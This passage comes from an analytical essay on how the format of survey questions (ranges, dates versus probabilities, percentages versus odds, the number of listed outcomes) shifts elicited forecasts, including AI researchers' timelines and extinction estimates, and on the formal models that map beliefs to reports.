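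Removing the ranges is a more drastic change. Pavlova (2024), in *Framing Effects in Consumer Expectations Surveys*, randomly assigned about 4,000 German consumers to four groups in September 2020. Two groups divided 100 percent probability among ranges, and two gave only a minimum, a maximum and a most likely rate. For each format, one group answered about "the inflation rate" and the other about "prices in general."

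Without the ranges, mean expected inflation was between 1.1 and 2.6 points higher, depending on the statistical model, and individual forecasts were less spread out. A pull toward equal shares would produce both differences, because the ranges were symmetrical around zero and equal shares would bring the average toward zero and widen the spread. But the two formats differ in much more than their defaults. Pavlova also had to assume where the outermost ranges ended to calculate an average from the format with ranges, and notes that the results are sensitive to this assumption. The experiment shows that format matters a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the number of ranges as the cause.

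It also shows that removing a format's influence doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. German inflation had been between −0.1 and 0.8 percent over the previous three months. The group asked about the "inflation rate" with ranges expected about 2 percent on average, while the group asked about the same rate without ranges expected more than 4 percent.

### Asking AI researchers for dates and for probabilities

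The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers have included a large split-sample test several times. Half of the respondents estimate the probability that AI will reach a milestone within a given number of years. The other half estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Grace and colleagues gave each person only one format throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

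People who give probabilities consistently put human-level AI later than people who give dates, although the two formats should produce the same forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a difference on every prediction question in the 2016 survey. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts from the date format were 57 percent shorter. The format was the only significant predictor of how soon respondents expected human-level AI among the survey features and personal characteristics they examined together. In 2023, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found that the date group gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the probability group.

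Asking for probabilities may plausibly pull answers toward 50 percent, because each question has two possible answers, yes and no, and the default of 1/n is therefore 50 percent. A question that asks for a date has no such default. We can check for this pull directly in the raw medians. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports that the median respondent in the date group put a 10 percent chance on human-level AI within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 years and 90 percent within 50 years. The medians in the probability group were 10 percent within 10 years, 30 percent within 20 years and 50 percent within 40 years.

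Suppose the dates reflect underlying beliefs and the probabilities are those same beliefs pulled toward 50 percent. The probabilities should then be too high when the underlying belief is below 50 percent and too low when it is above. Interpolating between the date group's three points gives its approximate probability for each of the other group's horizons.

| Horizon | Probability implied by the dates | Prediction from a pull toward 50% | Actual median probability |
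|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 23–30% | between this and 50% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 77–80% | between 50% and this | 50% |

A pull toward 50 percent doesn't explain the answers at the first two horizons. At 10 years, it would make the reported probability higher than the dates imply, but the reported probability is lower. At 20 years, the dates already imply 50 percent, so a pull would change nothing, yet the answers differ by 20 points. The 40-year answer differs in the predicted direction, but only a complete pull (λ = 0) would bring it to 50 percent. At all three horizons, the group asked for probabilities is less confident than the group asked for dates that AI will arrive in time.

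Comparing medians in this way has some justification. Adamczewski explains that, because each person's probability rises with time, taking the median of people's probabilities at each year gives the same combined curve as taking the median of their years at each probability.

The explanation also fails if we assume a different default. The three horizons divide the future into four periods: the first 10 years, the next 10, the following 20, and everything after that, including never. A respondent who started by giving each period an equal share would begin at 25, 50 and 75 percent for the three horizons. The date group's implied probabilities are close to those numbers, so a pull toward them would have changed very little.

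The questions about "full automation of labor," meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, give a similar result. The group asked for dates gave medians of 40, 70 and 100 years for probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent, which implies a probability of about 23 percent at 50 years. The group asked for probabilities gave a median of 10 percent at 50 years. Here too, a pull toward 50 percent should have raised the second group's answer.

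As in the five-way question, the low answers limit how strong the pull could be. With a λ of three quarters, no answer to a yes-or-no question would be below 12.5 percent. But at least half of the probability group gave 10 percent or less for human-level AI within 10 years, and at least half gave exactly zero for full automation within 10 years. Under the simple weighted sum, an answer of zero implies no pull at all. Adamczewski also found that over a quarter of respondents gave a 100 percent chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. These people presumably thought the answer was obvious, and the pull could be stronger on questions where they were less sure.

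A pull toward 50 percent could still be present. If researchers privately expect human-level AI even later than the probability format suggests, the pull could be raising their low probabilities while something else makes their dates far too early. The comparison rules out the pull as the explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show what researchers would answer without any influence from the format.

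The cause is still unknown. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate, so it averaged the two, and later AI Impacts surveys have also combined them. The 2023 survey's headline forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2047 is 24 years out, between the 17 and 34 years from the separate groups. Combining the formats is a reasonable compromise, but it removes their influence only if they err by similar amounts in opposite directions.

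Questions that will soon have answers could help settle which format to trust. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports a study in which 1,147 people answered 36 forecasting questions in two formats, giving values for fixed probabilities and probabilities for fixed values. In a simulation, measuring a forecaster's skill took fewer questions with the first format, which corresponds to asking for dates. That helps identify good forecasters, but it doesn't show that asking for dates better captures what AI researchers believe.

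### Tasks, occupations and extinction

The largest gap in the 2023 survey was between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about occupations, and it has nothing to do with defaults. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

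Both questions came in the date and probability formats, so their defaults match. When asked about the next 20 years, the median respondent gave a 30 percent chance for tasks and 2 percent for occupations. The default for both was 50 percent. A pull toward 50 percent would bring these answers closer together, so it can't have caused the gap between them.

An occupation is arguably a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and Grace and colleagues call the gap between the two forecasts surprising. But the two questions differed in their wording and in what came before them. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think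 of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just pictured the hardest job to automate, they would probably choose a later date for automating all of them.

In Pavlova's experiment, only about a quarter of the people asked about the inflation rate said they had thought mostly about Germany's inflation rate. Another 41 percent said they had thought mostly about everyday prices such as food and gasoline, compared with 47 percent of those asked about prices in general. AI researchers may likewise be picturing something narrower, or much broader, than the question's definition.

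Adamczewski recommends combining the task and occupation answers into one forecast, which reaches a 50 percent chance in 2073. He does so partly because the earlier task forecast has received far more publicity than the occupation forecast, although the survey gave both equal prominence. A combined figure prevents people from choosing the date they prefer. But it also hides a disagreement of nearly 70 years between two groups of similar experts, so readers need the separate figures too.

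The survey's three questions on human extinction have smaller differences in wording, and the default stays at 50 percent. The first was about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, and 47 percent of respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance. The share was 51 percent when the stated cause was human inability to control future AI systems, and 41 percent when the first question was limited to the next 100 years.

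The lower figure for the next 100 years makes sense, because the time limit excludes later catastrophes. The loss-of-control figure is higher than the general one, but it shouldn't be, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But with 1,321 answers to the general version and 661 to the loss-of-control version, the four-point difference could plausibly be chance.

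Small changes in wording shifted AI researchers' extinction estimates only modestly. But every version asked for a percentage, and a change to that part of the format had a far larger effect on the general public's answers.

### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated and debated the risk of global catastrophes. Its organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI.

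In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X." The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5 percent, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

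The follow-up changed the response scale and added the examples at the same time, so either could have moved the answers. On a percentage scale, people naturally express "very unlikely" as 1 or 2 percent, while odds make it easy to write 1 in a million. The examples include several extremely rare events, which may have acted as anchors. The odds question also came second, after people had had time to think about extinction. Randomly assigning people to one of four versions, in percentages or odds and with or without examples, would separate the scale's effect from that of the examples.

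A pull toward 50 percent can't explain the drop on its own. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so the default is one half whether it is written as 50 percent or 1 in 2. The result does show how poorly a percentage can represent a belief that something is very unlikely. Under a weak pull (λ = 0.9), a person who considers extinction practically impossible would report 5 percent, the actual median in the first survey. But the same pull would also produce an answer of about 1 in 20 on the odds question, and respondents gave much lower odds.

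It is disputed whether AI experts would react in the same way. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post that presented the tournament, a reader asked whether the high estimates of AI risk were just a result of anchoring. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, answered that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member thought it probably influenced tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on these risks, so the format could sway them less, and because superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

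The reader accepted that the effect would be smaller but objected that nobody had measured how much smaller. An effect this large could shrink a great deal and still matter. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.38 percent, and AI experts gave it 3 percent. The reader's example had the superforecasters' estimate falling by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, which would put both groups at 3 or 4 in a million. The experts' estimate would then no longer justify much concern by itself, and the well-known disagreement between the two groups would disappear.

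Grace and colleagues likewise suggest that technical training may make AI researchers less susceptible, and offer a small piece of evidence. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If percentages inflate the estimates of people who aren't used to thinking about rare events, these respondents should have given lower ones. But people who worry about AI are also more likely to spend time thinking about its risks, so this can't replace an experiment. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

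The percentage-and-odds result is therefore a strong reason to be cautious about the public's estimates of very small risks. Whether the same problem affects experts is an open question. The result matters less for forecasts in the middle of the scale, such as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, because people can easily express those as percentages.

### The test that AI forecasts still lack

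The AI comparisons so far vary dates, wording or the response scale. None varies the number of outcomes experts must split their probability across while keeping an event's meaning fixed, as Becker and colleagues did for inflation. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also produced the Technological Richter Scale ratings, would be a natural place to try this test.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports how 339 experts divided 100 percent among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. On average, they gave 28 percent to slow and 23 percent to rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. Critics wanted an option for a near standstill, which the economists' survey also lacked. One of the panel's researchers replied in late 2025 that more scenarios would make the survey more burdensome, and that the team was testing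 LEAP for framing effects and would share more later. The team does not appear to have published those results yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update repeats a question from the first survey, which tracks changes in opinion over time but doesn't compare formats.

The critics' proposal would make a good split-sample test. Half of the panel would see the existing three scenarios, and the other half would also see a fourth in which AI barely improves. The new scenario covers cases that would otherwise count as "slow," so "moderate" and "rapid" keep their meaning while their combined default falls from 67 to 50 percent. With a λ of three quarters, their combined reported probability should fall by about four points, from 72 to 68 percent. If it stayed at 72, that would be some evidence that the experts' answers don't depend on the list of scenarios.

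Murphy and colleagues ask experts to forecast what the panel itself will say in 2030 about which scenario came true. An expert who expects the panelists to disagree might spread their answer across the scenarios for that reason alone. This wouldn't invalidate the comparison, since both halves would get the same instruction, but adding a fourth scenario could change how much disagreement experts expect.

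A bigger obstacle is that the panel is small. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a test that divides 339 experts into two groups has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a four-point fall. Varying the number of outcomes in several questions and pooling the results could improve those odds. AI Impacts' 2023 question about long-run effects had enough answers for a test to detect a shift of that size almost every time.

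## Interpreting answers of 50 percent

An answer of exactly 50 percent to a yes-or-no question is hard to interpret because it matches the question's default. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when a computer system would first be capable of subjective experience. The median AI researcher or policy specialist gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2040. That answer could be a considered forecast of even odds, but it could also mean "I don't know," be a rounded number, or reflect a different belief that the format pulled toward 50.

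### Four ways to arrive at 50

Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that computers can have experiences at all and, if they can, a 55 percent chance that such a system will exist by 2040. That person should put the overall chance of such a system by 2040 at 49.5 percent. An answer of 50 percent then accurately reports a latent belief, and the person should be roughly indifferent between the two sides of an even bet.

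Some people answer 50 percent because they have no forecast. Obama seems to have done this when he called the estimates of whether bin Laden was in the compound a flip of the coin. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin raised the problem in the title of their 1999 paper, *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* Enke and Graeber cite it for the view that such answers in economic surveys mean "I don't know." An analyst who averages these answers with the rest is counting missing forecasts as forecasts of even odds.

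A 50 can also stand for a range of beliefs. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten writes it for any belief from 45 to 55 percent, while someone who uses only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 writes it for anything from about 38 to 62. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari have proposed judging how coarsely a person rounds from their other answers, and then treating each answer as a range. If a respondent writes 3 and 62 elsewhere in a survey and 50 here, their belief is probably close to 50 percent. If all their other answers are 0 or 100, it could be anywhere from 25 to 75.

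A partial pull toward the default moves answers closer to 50 percent but rarely to exactly 50. Under the straight weighted sum, a person who believes 40 percent and has a λ of three quarters reports 42.5. They would report exactly 50 only if they believed exactly 50 or rounded their answer. With a complete pull (λ = 0), a person reports 50 whatever they believe, so an analyst can learn no more from that answer than from "I don't know."

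### Measuring people's doubt about their own answers

*Cognitive uncertainty* is Enke and Graeber's term for a person's doubt about whether their answer is the best one given the information they have. It differs from uncertainty about the event. For example, most people are sure that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, although they don't know how it will land.

To measure cognitive uncertainty, Enke and Graeber first asked people for a probability. On the next screen, they asked how certain each person was, from 0 to 100 percent, that the best possible answer was within one point of their own. Cognitive uncertainty is 100 percent minus that certainty. People reported some doubt about 93 percent of their answers to probability puzzles and 97 percent of their stock market forecasts. The measure seems to capture something real, because people who saw the same puzzle twice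 reported similar doubt both times (a correlation of 0.68), and those with more doubt changed their answers more.

In this model, a response is a weighted average of the person's own estimate and a default. This is the same linear weighted sum as before (the main alternative is a power formula), but with a rough estimate in place of the latent belief. The estimate is right on average but varies from one attempt to the next, and the more it varies, the less weight (λ) it gets. The pull toward the default can therefore differ between people, and between two questions answered by the same person.

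The puzzles allow a direct estimate of λ because they have correct answers. A computer picks one of two bags, with known odds, and draws one or more balls from it. The participant knows how many red and blue balls each bag contains and judges the chance that the computer picked bag A. If answers rise by seven percentage points for every ten-point rise in the correct probability, the slope is 0.7, and so is λ under the weighted average.

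The slope was 0.71 among people who reported no doubt and about 0.50 at a cognitive uncertainty of 50 percent. So the pull toward the default was stronger among people who reported more doubt, but it also affected those who felt sure of their answers. When Enke and Graeber estimated the default from these data instead of assuming it, they got 52 percent.

In a 2021 version of the study, Enke and Graeber also asked roughly 2,000 people to estimate probabilities about the American economy, such as the chance that inflation was below a certain rate in a randomly chosen year. Participants expressed their doubt by widening a range around their answer by up to 30 points on each side. The table gives the slopes for people who did not widen the range and for those who widened it fully.

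| Subject of the estimate | Slope with no doubt | Slope with the most doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Household incomes | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Inflation | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Stock market returns | 0.69 | 0.16 |

If the true probability for inflation rose from 20 to 80 percent, the answers of the most certain people would rise by about 46 points and those of the least certain by about 10. A separate group of 400 people who estimated future values gave almost identical results.

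These slopes probably overstate the pull. Someone who knows little about past inflation should give answers near the middle, so part of the flattening simply reflects ignorance. The bag puzzles avoid this problem by giving participants all the relevant facts. However, Enke and Graeber also dropped the 5 percent of answers furthest on the wrong side, which makes the slopes steeper than in the full data and the pull look weaker.

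Later work has found the same basic pattern. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 experiments on subjects including saving, taxes and forecasting. In 93 percent of them, people with more cognitive uncertainty responded significantly less to the facts of the problem. None of these results comes from a survey of AI experts, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

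### Raising the doubt and moving the default

People who doubt their answers may also differ from others in other ways, so Enke and Graeber increased doubt experimentally as well. In one version of the bag puzzles, they replaced simple percentages with arithmetic, such as 7 × 6 ÷ 2 − 11 for 10 percent. Cognitive uncertainty rose by 48 percent, and answers moved closer to the middle.

In another version, participants learned only that the number of red balls lay somewhere in a range, which made the problem harder without changing the correct answer. Their cognitive uncertainty rose by a third, and their answers moved toward 50. The slope fell from 0.72 to 0.21 according to Enke and Graeber's regression table, or from 0.81 to 0.35 according to their text.

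Paying people to try harder had little effect on their answers. In a test with 150 participants, one of six puzzles was far more likely than the others to determine their pay. Participants spent about 20 percent longer on that puzzle, but the slope rose only from 0.59 to 0.66, which could be due to chance. Larger payments to experts might therefore do little to reduce the number of 50s in an AI survey.

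Enke and Graeber also tried to move the default by replacing the two bags with ten and dividing bag B's share of the probability among the nine bags other than A. The correct answer for bag A stayed the same while its default fell from 50 to 10 percent. Across 1,000 participants, answers for bag A were 3.75 points lower with ten bags. The difference was about 2 points among people with no doubt and 8 points among those with the most doubt, as the weighted average predicts.

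But the overall difference was much smaller than expected. With a slope of 0.64, a 40-point fall in the default should have lowered answers by about 14 points, but the actual drop fits a default that fell only from 50 to about 40. One likely reason is that participants typed a single probability for bag A, and the screen then showed the combined probability of all the other bags. Participants could therefore still think of two possibilities, much as people in the Sunday experiment could think of seven days when the wording suggested two possibilities.

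A similar experiment with lotteries had a clear effect on gains but not on losses, and in the 2023 article Enke and Graeber call the results of such experiments mixed. So the evidence that doubt moves answers toward the middle is much stronger than the evidence that the middle is always 1/n, where n is the number of outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 100, 50 is both the midpoint and the default for a yes-or-no question, so some people who answer 50 may be choosing the midpoint without thinking about the number of outcomes.

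### How a few 50s change an average

Suppose 30 percent of respondents answer 50 percent to mean "I don't know," and the other 70 percent give answers that average 10 percent. The overall mean is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 percent. That is more than twice the average among people who have a forecast, and possibly nobody in the survey thinks the chance is near 22 percent.

A partial pull can produce the same mean. If everyone believes 10 percent and has a λ of 0.7, everyone reports 22 percent. Reversing the pull for each person recovers the 10 percent in this case, but in the first case it would turn an answer of 10 percent into −7 percent and leave every answer of 50 percent unchanged.

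Deleting the 50s can also be wrong. It lowers the mean to 10, which is correct only if every 50 meant "I don't know." If half were real forecasts of even odds, the mean among people with a forecast would be about 17. When an analyst can't tell which 50s are real forecasts, publishing the mean both with and without the 50s is safer.

A change in the share of people who answer 50 because they don't know can also create a false trend. If that share falls from 30 to 10 percent as the subject becomes more familiar, and everyone else's forecasts still average 10 percent, the mean answer drops from 22 to 14 percent. Enke and Graeber warn that differences between demographic groups in economic expectations could likewise reflect different amounts of cognitive noise instead of different beliefs. In their stock market question, women reported 11 points more cognitive uncertainty than men, so a pull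 toward 50 could make the two groups' forecasts differ even if their underlying estimates were the same.

### Checks an analyst can run

The easiest check is a histogram with a separate bar for every whole number. If people are rounding to the nearest ten, the bars at 40 and 60 should also stand out. If the bar at 50 is much taller than both, that suggests some people are using the number to mean "I don't know," though very coarse rounding could also produce this pattern. A bar covering 45 to 55 would hide the spike at 50 by combining it with nearby forecasts.

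A follow-up question can ask people who wrote 50 whether they think the event is as likely as not or are simply unsure of the chances. Some will reasonably say both. For example, a person might be evenly torn between a theory of consciousness that implies digital minds by 2040 and another that rules them out. That person is deeply unsure and also has a latent belief of 50 percent. Asking people who wrote 40 or 60 the same question also helps, since many of them may be unsure too.

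Another option is to ask for a range. Someone who answers 50 and considers 45 to 55 plausible probably has a forecast, while someone who considers 5 to 95 plausible probably doesn't. The widths are useful for comparing people but shouldn't be taken literally. Enke and Graeber found that participants put about equally wide ranges around their valuations of lotteries whether the instructions called for 75 or 100 percent confidence.

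Researchers can also ask for the chance that the event will *not* happen, but this does little to separate the four meanings. If each wording goes to a random half of the sample, the two averages should total about 100 under all four meanings, because 50 is its own complement and the pull toward it is symmetrical. A different total would suggest that answers lean toward some other number. For example, with a λ of three quarters and a default of 30 percent under both wordings, the averages would total 90.

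The most informative check is to ask half the sample about three outcomes instead of two. For digital minds, these could be "by 2040," "from 2041 to 2100" and "later or never." The first outcome means the same as before, but its default answer falls from 50 to 33 percent. The table shows the histogram, range and check result to expect under each of the four meanings.

| Meaning of a 50 | Histogram | Range | With three outcomes |
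|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of one half | No unusual spike | Often narrow | Stays at 50 |
| "I don't know" | Spike at 50 | Very wide | Probably moves to about 33 |
| Rounded number | Spikes at other round numbers too | Moderate | Stays near 50 |
| Partial pull | Answers crowd toward 50 | Often wide | Falls by a few points |

A spike in answers that moves when the number of outcomes changes is much easier to detect than a small change in the mean. If 20 percent of people write 50 when there are two outcomes and 5 percent do so when there are three, 100 people in each half of the sample are enough to show a clear difference. Detecting a four-point shift in the mean requires about 600 in each half. But a spike that stays at 50 wouldn't prove that people think the odds are even. Some may write 50 out of habit and divide the rest between the other two outcomes, and the small effect of the ten bags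 suggests that people don't always adopt a new default.

### Digital minds by 2040

Caviola and Saad ran their survey in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only systems with at least roughly the capacity for welfare of a typical human. For the whole sample, the median estimate of the chance that such a system would exist was 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

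The 50 percent for 2040 is the median of one group, the 18 specialists in AI research and policy. Researchers who study digital minds had a median of 50.5 percent, philosophers and other academics 35 percent, and the seven professional forecasters 15 percent. All the groups answered the same question, so the default alone can't explain the differences.

A median of 50 doesn't show that anyone answered 50. If all 18 AI specialists answered, their median is the midpoint between the ninth and tenth ranked answers, which could have been 40 and 60. Answers can also spike at 50 when the median is somewhere else, as seems to have happened when the same survey asked whether digital minds would arrive before AI that matches people at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median was 27.5 percent, but Caviola and Saad describe the distribution as somewhat bimodal, with the largest group at or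 near zero and another clustered around 50. They interpret the second cluster as a sign of substantial uncertainty. That may be right, but the cluster could also include people who really considered the two orders equally likely.

In their written results for 2040, Caviola and Saad report a mean of 39.8 percent and a median of 40 percent, but they don't mention a cluster at 50 or say how many people gave that answer. Their data are public, so anyone can count those answers.

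The reported mean for 2025 was 8.3 percent, so at most a sixth of participants could have written 50 for that year, even if everyone else wrote zero. This means that few people can have written 50 for every date to mean "I don't know." Participants could still have done so for 2040 alone, perhaps because 2025 seemed obviously too soon.

The AI specialists also predicted their own group's median answer. Their predictions averaged 32 percent, well below the actual median of 50. Since most of them were presumably unsure about their colleagues' views, this is evidence against a habit of writing 50 whenever in doubt. The evidence is weak because predicting other people's answers is a different task from forecasting an event.

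Participants' comments can partly replace a follow-up question. Some explained that their forecasts depended on when human-level AI would arrive, or that they had allowed for a catastrophe that would prevent digital minds from being created. An answer of 50 percent is more likely to be a forecast if it comes with such an explanation. The comments matter more because the survey asked for single numbers. Caviola and Saad suggest that future surveys could let people give ranges.

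The 2040 answers are especially difficult to interpret because 50 percent is both the default for a yes-or-no question and the result of giving each period an equal share. Participants gave probabilities for 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2100, which divide the future into six periods if "after 2100 or never" counts as the last, and three of the six end by 2040. Leaving out 2025 and 2030 for half of the sample would separate the two defaults, because equal shares would then imply 25 percent for 2040 while the yes-or-no default would remain at 50. With 67 participants, though, each half would have only about 33 people, enough to detect a large spike in answers moving from 50 to 25 percent but not a modest pull toward either default.

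## Choosing a model of how beliefs become reports

The examples so far have mostly used the straight weighted sum, which puts a report a fixed share of the way from the default to the latent belief. Psychologists and economists have proposed other mappings from belief to report. The choice of mapping hardly matters for beliefs in the middle of the scale, but it matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose an expert thinks an AI catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance and answers a question with three outcomes. With a pull parameter of 0.7, the weighted sum gives a report of about 10 percent, while the main alternative gives 0.6 percent.

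The evidence for these models comes from topics such as weather and coin tosses, so applying any of them to AI forecasts is an extrapolation.

### Support theory

The oldest of the models is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). It assumes that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, a positive number for how strong the case for it seems, and the report is that description's share of the total:

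report for A = support for A ÷ total support for all listed outcomes.

A survey might list three effects AI could have by 2050: a catastrophe, serious but recoverable harm, or neither. If their supports are 2, 3 and 5, the reports are 20, 30 and 50 percent. If the survey then splits recoverable harm into "mainly accidental" and "mainly deliberate," respondents think of examples for each, so each might have a support of 2, for a combined 4 instead of 3. Because total support rises from 10 to 11, recoverable harm goes up from 30 to 36 percent and catastrophe drops from 20 to 18 percent, although nobody has learned anything about catastrophe.

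The example depends on the parts having at least as much support as the whole, a property called subadditivity. *Support Theory* reports experiments that confirm both effects in the example. Describing an event in more detail raises its judged probability, and describing the alternatives in more detail lowers it. Subadditivity was stronger for probabilities than for frequencies, and stronger when the evidence was compatible with several of the possibilities. Much evidence about AI is compatible with several possibilities. For example, finding that a model deceives its testers makes accidents, misuse and loss of control all seem more likely.

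With only two outcomes, the two shares must total 100 percent, so estimates of the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't should also total 100 percent, even when they come from different people. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports pairs of judgments that totaled more than 100 percent and pairs that totaled less. This is also a problem for the other models in this section, which all make the same prediction when the default is 50 percent.

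Support theory is flexible enough to describe many framing effects, but it includes no account of how support relates to a latent belief. An analyst who wants to infer beliefs from reports has to add one.

### Adding the number of outcomes

*Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* and a 2006 paper by See, Fox and Rottenstreich extend support theory by adding the ignorance prior. Their model uses odds, which are a probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so 20 percent is 20/80, or 0.25. In logarithms,

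log odds of report = λ × log(support for A ÷ support for the rest) + (1 − λ) × log(number of outcomes in A ÷ number in the rest).

The first term represents what the person knows, and the second represents the default. If relative support equals the odds of the latent belief, the formula converts that belief directly into a report.

In the Sunday question, someone with no forecast has a latent belief of 1/7, or odds of 1/6. Under the seven-way wording, Sunday is one outcome against six, so the default odds are also 1/6 and the report is 14 percent. Under the two-way wording, it is one outcome against one, so the default odds are 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the second term disappears. With λ = 0.7, the reported odds are (1/6)^0.7 ≈ 0.285, or 22 percent. Ding and Feldman's medians were 15 and 23.75 percent. The weighted sum fits about as well, giving 14 and 25 percent, so this question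 doesn't distinguish between the two models.

Because the count refers to the outcomes a respondent has in mind, the model is useful for a question about a single event whose wording suggests a longer list. It works less well for a forced split, because the predicted reports may not add up to 100 percent. If an expert believes 10, 30 and 60 percent and we apply the formula to each outcome against the other two, we get 14.9, 31.0 and 51.9 percent, which total 97.7. Comparing the listed outcomes in pairs avoids this, because each outcome then counts as one and the second term is always zero. The ratio of any two reports is then the ratio of the two beliefs raised to the power λ. Suleymanov's rule, derived below from different premises, is the same.

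### The weighted average

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, by Clemen and Ulu, combines support and the default by simple addition. Treating support as the latent belief gives the weighted sum from earlier sections:

report = λ × latent belief + (1 − λ)/n.

If a survey asks about each outcome separately, every answer is a yes-or-no judgment with a default of 50 percent. With λ = 0.7, the default contributes 15 points to each answer. The answers for two exhaustive outcomes still total 100 percent, but those for five total 0.7 × 100 + 5 × 15 = 145 percent. Suleymanov cites an experiment in which people's probabilities tended to total more than 100 percent when nobody told them to make the numbers add up.

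The formula could arise from people thinking through only a few cases. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people estimate a probability by imagining how things might turn out several times and counting the results. Small counts give extreme answers (a single imagined case would give 0 or 100 percent), so in this model people temper them, as if every outcome had already come up α times. With N imagined cases and n outcomes,

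report = (cases in which A happens + α) ÷ (N + n × α).

If α is 1 and a person imagines one case, they answer a yes-or-no question with either 33 or 67 percent. Averaging the formula over many people or attempts gives the weighted average with λ = N/(N + n × α). For five imagined cases and α = 1, λ is 0.71 for a yes-or-no question, 0.63 for three outcomes and 0.5 for five. Longer lists therefore produce a stronger pull, because the same few cases are spread over more outcomes.

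This would complicate split-sample tests. The latent belief cancels out of the difference between the two formats' average reports only if λ is the same in both, and under the sampling account it isn't. With the same five cases, a belief of 10 percent produces average reports of 21 percent for a yes-or-no question and 15 percent for a five-way split, a gap of about 6 points. A belief of 35 percent produces 39 and 27.5 percent, a gap of almost 12. An analyst who assumed one λ would mistake the larger gap for a stronger pull.

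Addition also makes it easy to include other influences. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) adds two anchors that come from a person's previous answers. According to a summary of the underlying project on Grantome, a database of research grants, people tend to give a number close to their last one, or to calculate an answer from earlier ones using the laws of probability. Suppose the belief has a weight of 0.7, the default 0.2 and the last answer 0.1. An expert who believes 10 percent, sees three outcomes and has just written 40 percent reports 7 + 6.7 + 4 = 17.7 percent.

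The project's researchers found both partition dependence and carryover for most questions and people, and changing the layout or order of the questions reduced the biases without removing them. AI surveys often ask about a series of dates, as Caviola and Saad did for digital minds. A respondent's answer for 2040 may therefore be influenced by the answer they just gave for 2030, and an analyst whose model omits this carryover could attribute its effect to the default.

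### A compromise between belief and staying noncommittal

Suleymanov turns the preference for staying noncommittal into a formula. In his model, people weigh it against wanting to report something close to their belief. The model measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they match. It measures being noncommittal by entropy, which is highest for equal shares and zero when one outcome gets 100 percent. The person chooses the report that minimizes

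λ × divergence of the report from the belief − (1 − λ) × entropy of the report.

Write b for the belief in an outcome and r for its report. The divergence is the sum of r × ln(r/b) over all outcomes, and the entropy is minus the sum of r × ln(r). Substituting these, the quantity to minimize simplifies to

sum of r × ln(r) − λ × sum of r × ln(b).

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the result. This requires ln(r) − λ × ln(b) to be the same for every outcome, so each report must be proportional to b raised to the power λ. Dividing by the total makes the reports add to 100 percent:

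report for A = (belief in A)^λ ÷ sum of (belief)^λ over all listed outcomes.

This power rule is a special case of support theory in which support equals belief raised to the power λ. A λ of 0 or 1 means the same as in the weighted average, but Suleymanov also allows a λ above 1, which describes someone who reports more extreme probabilities than they believe.

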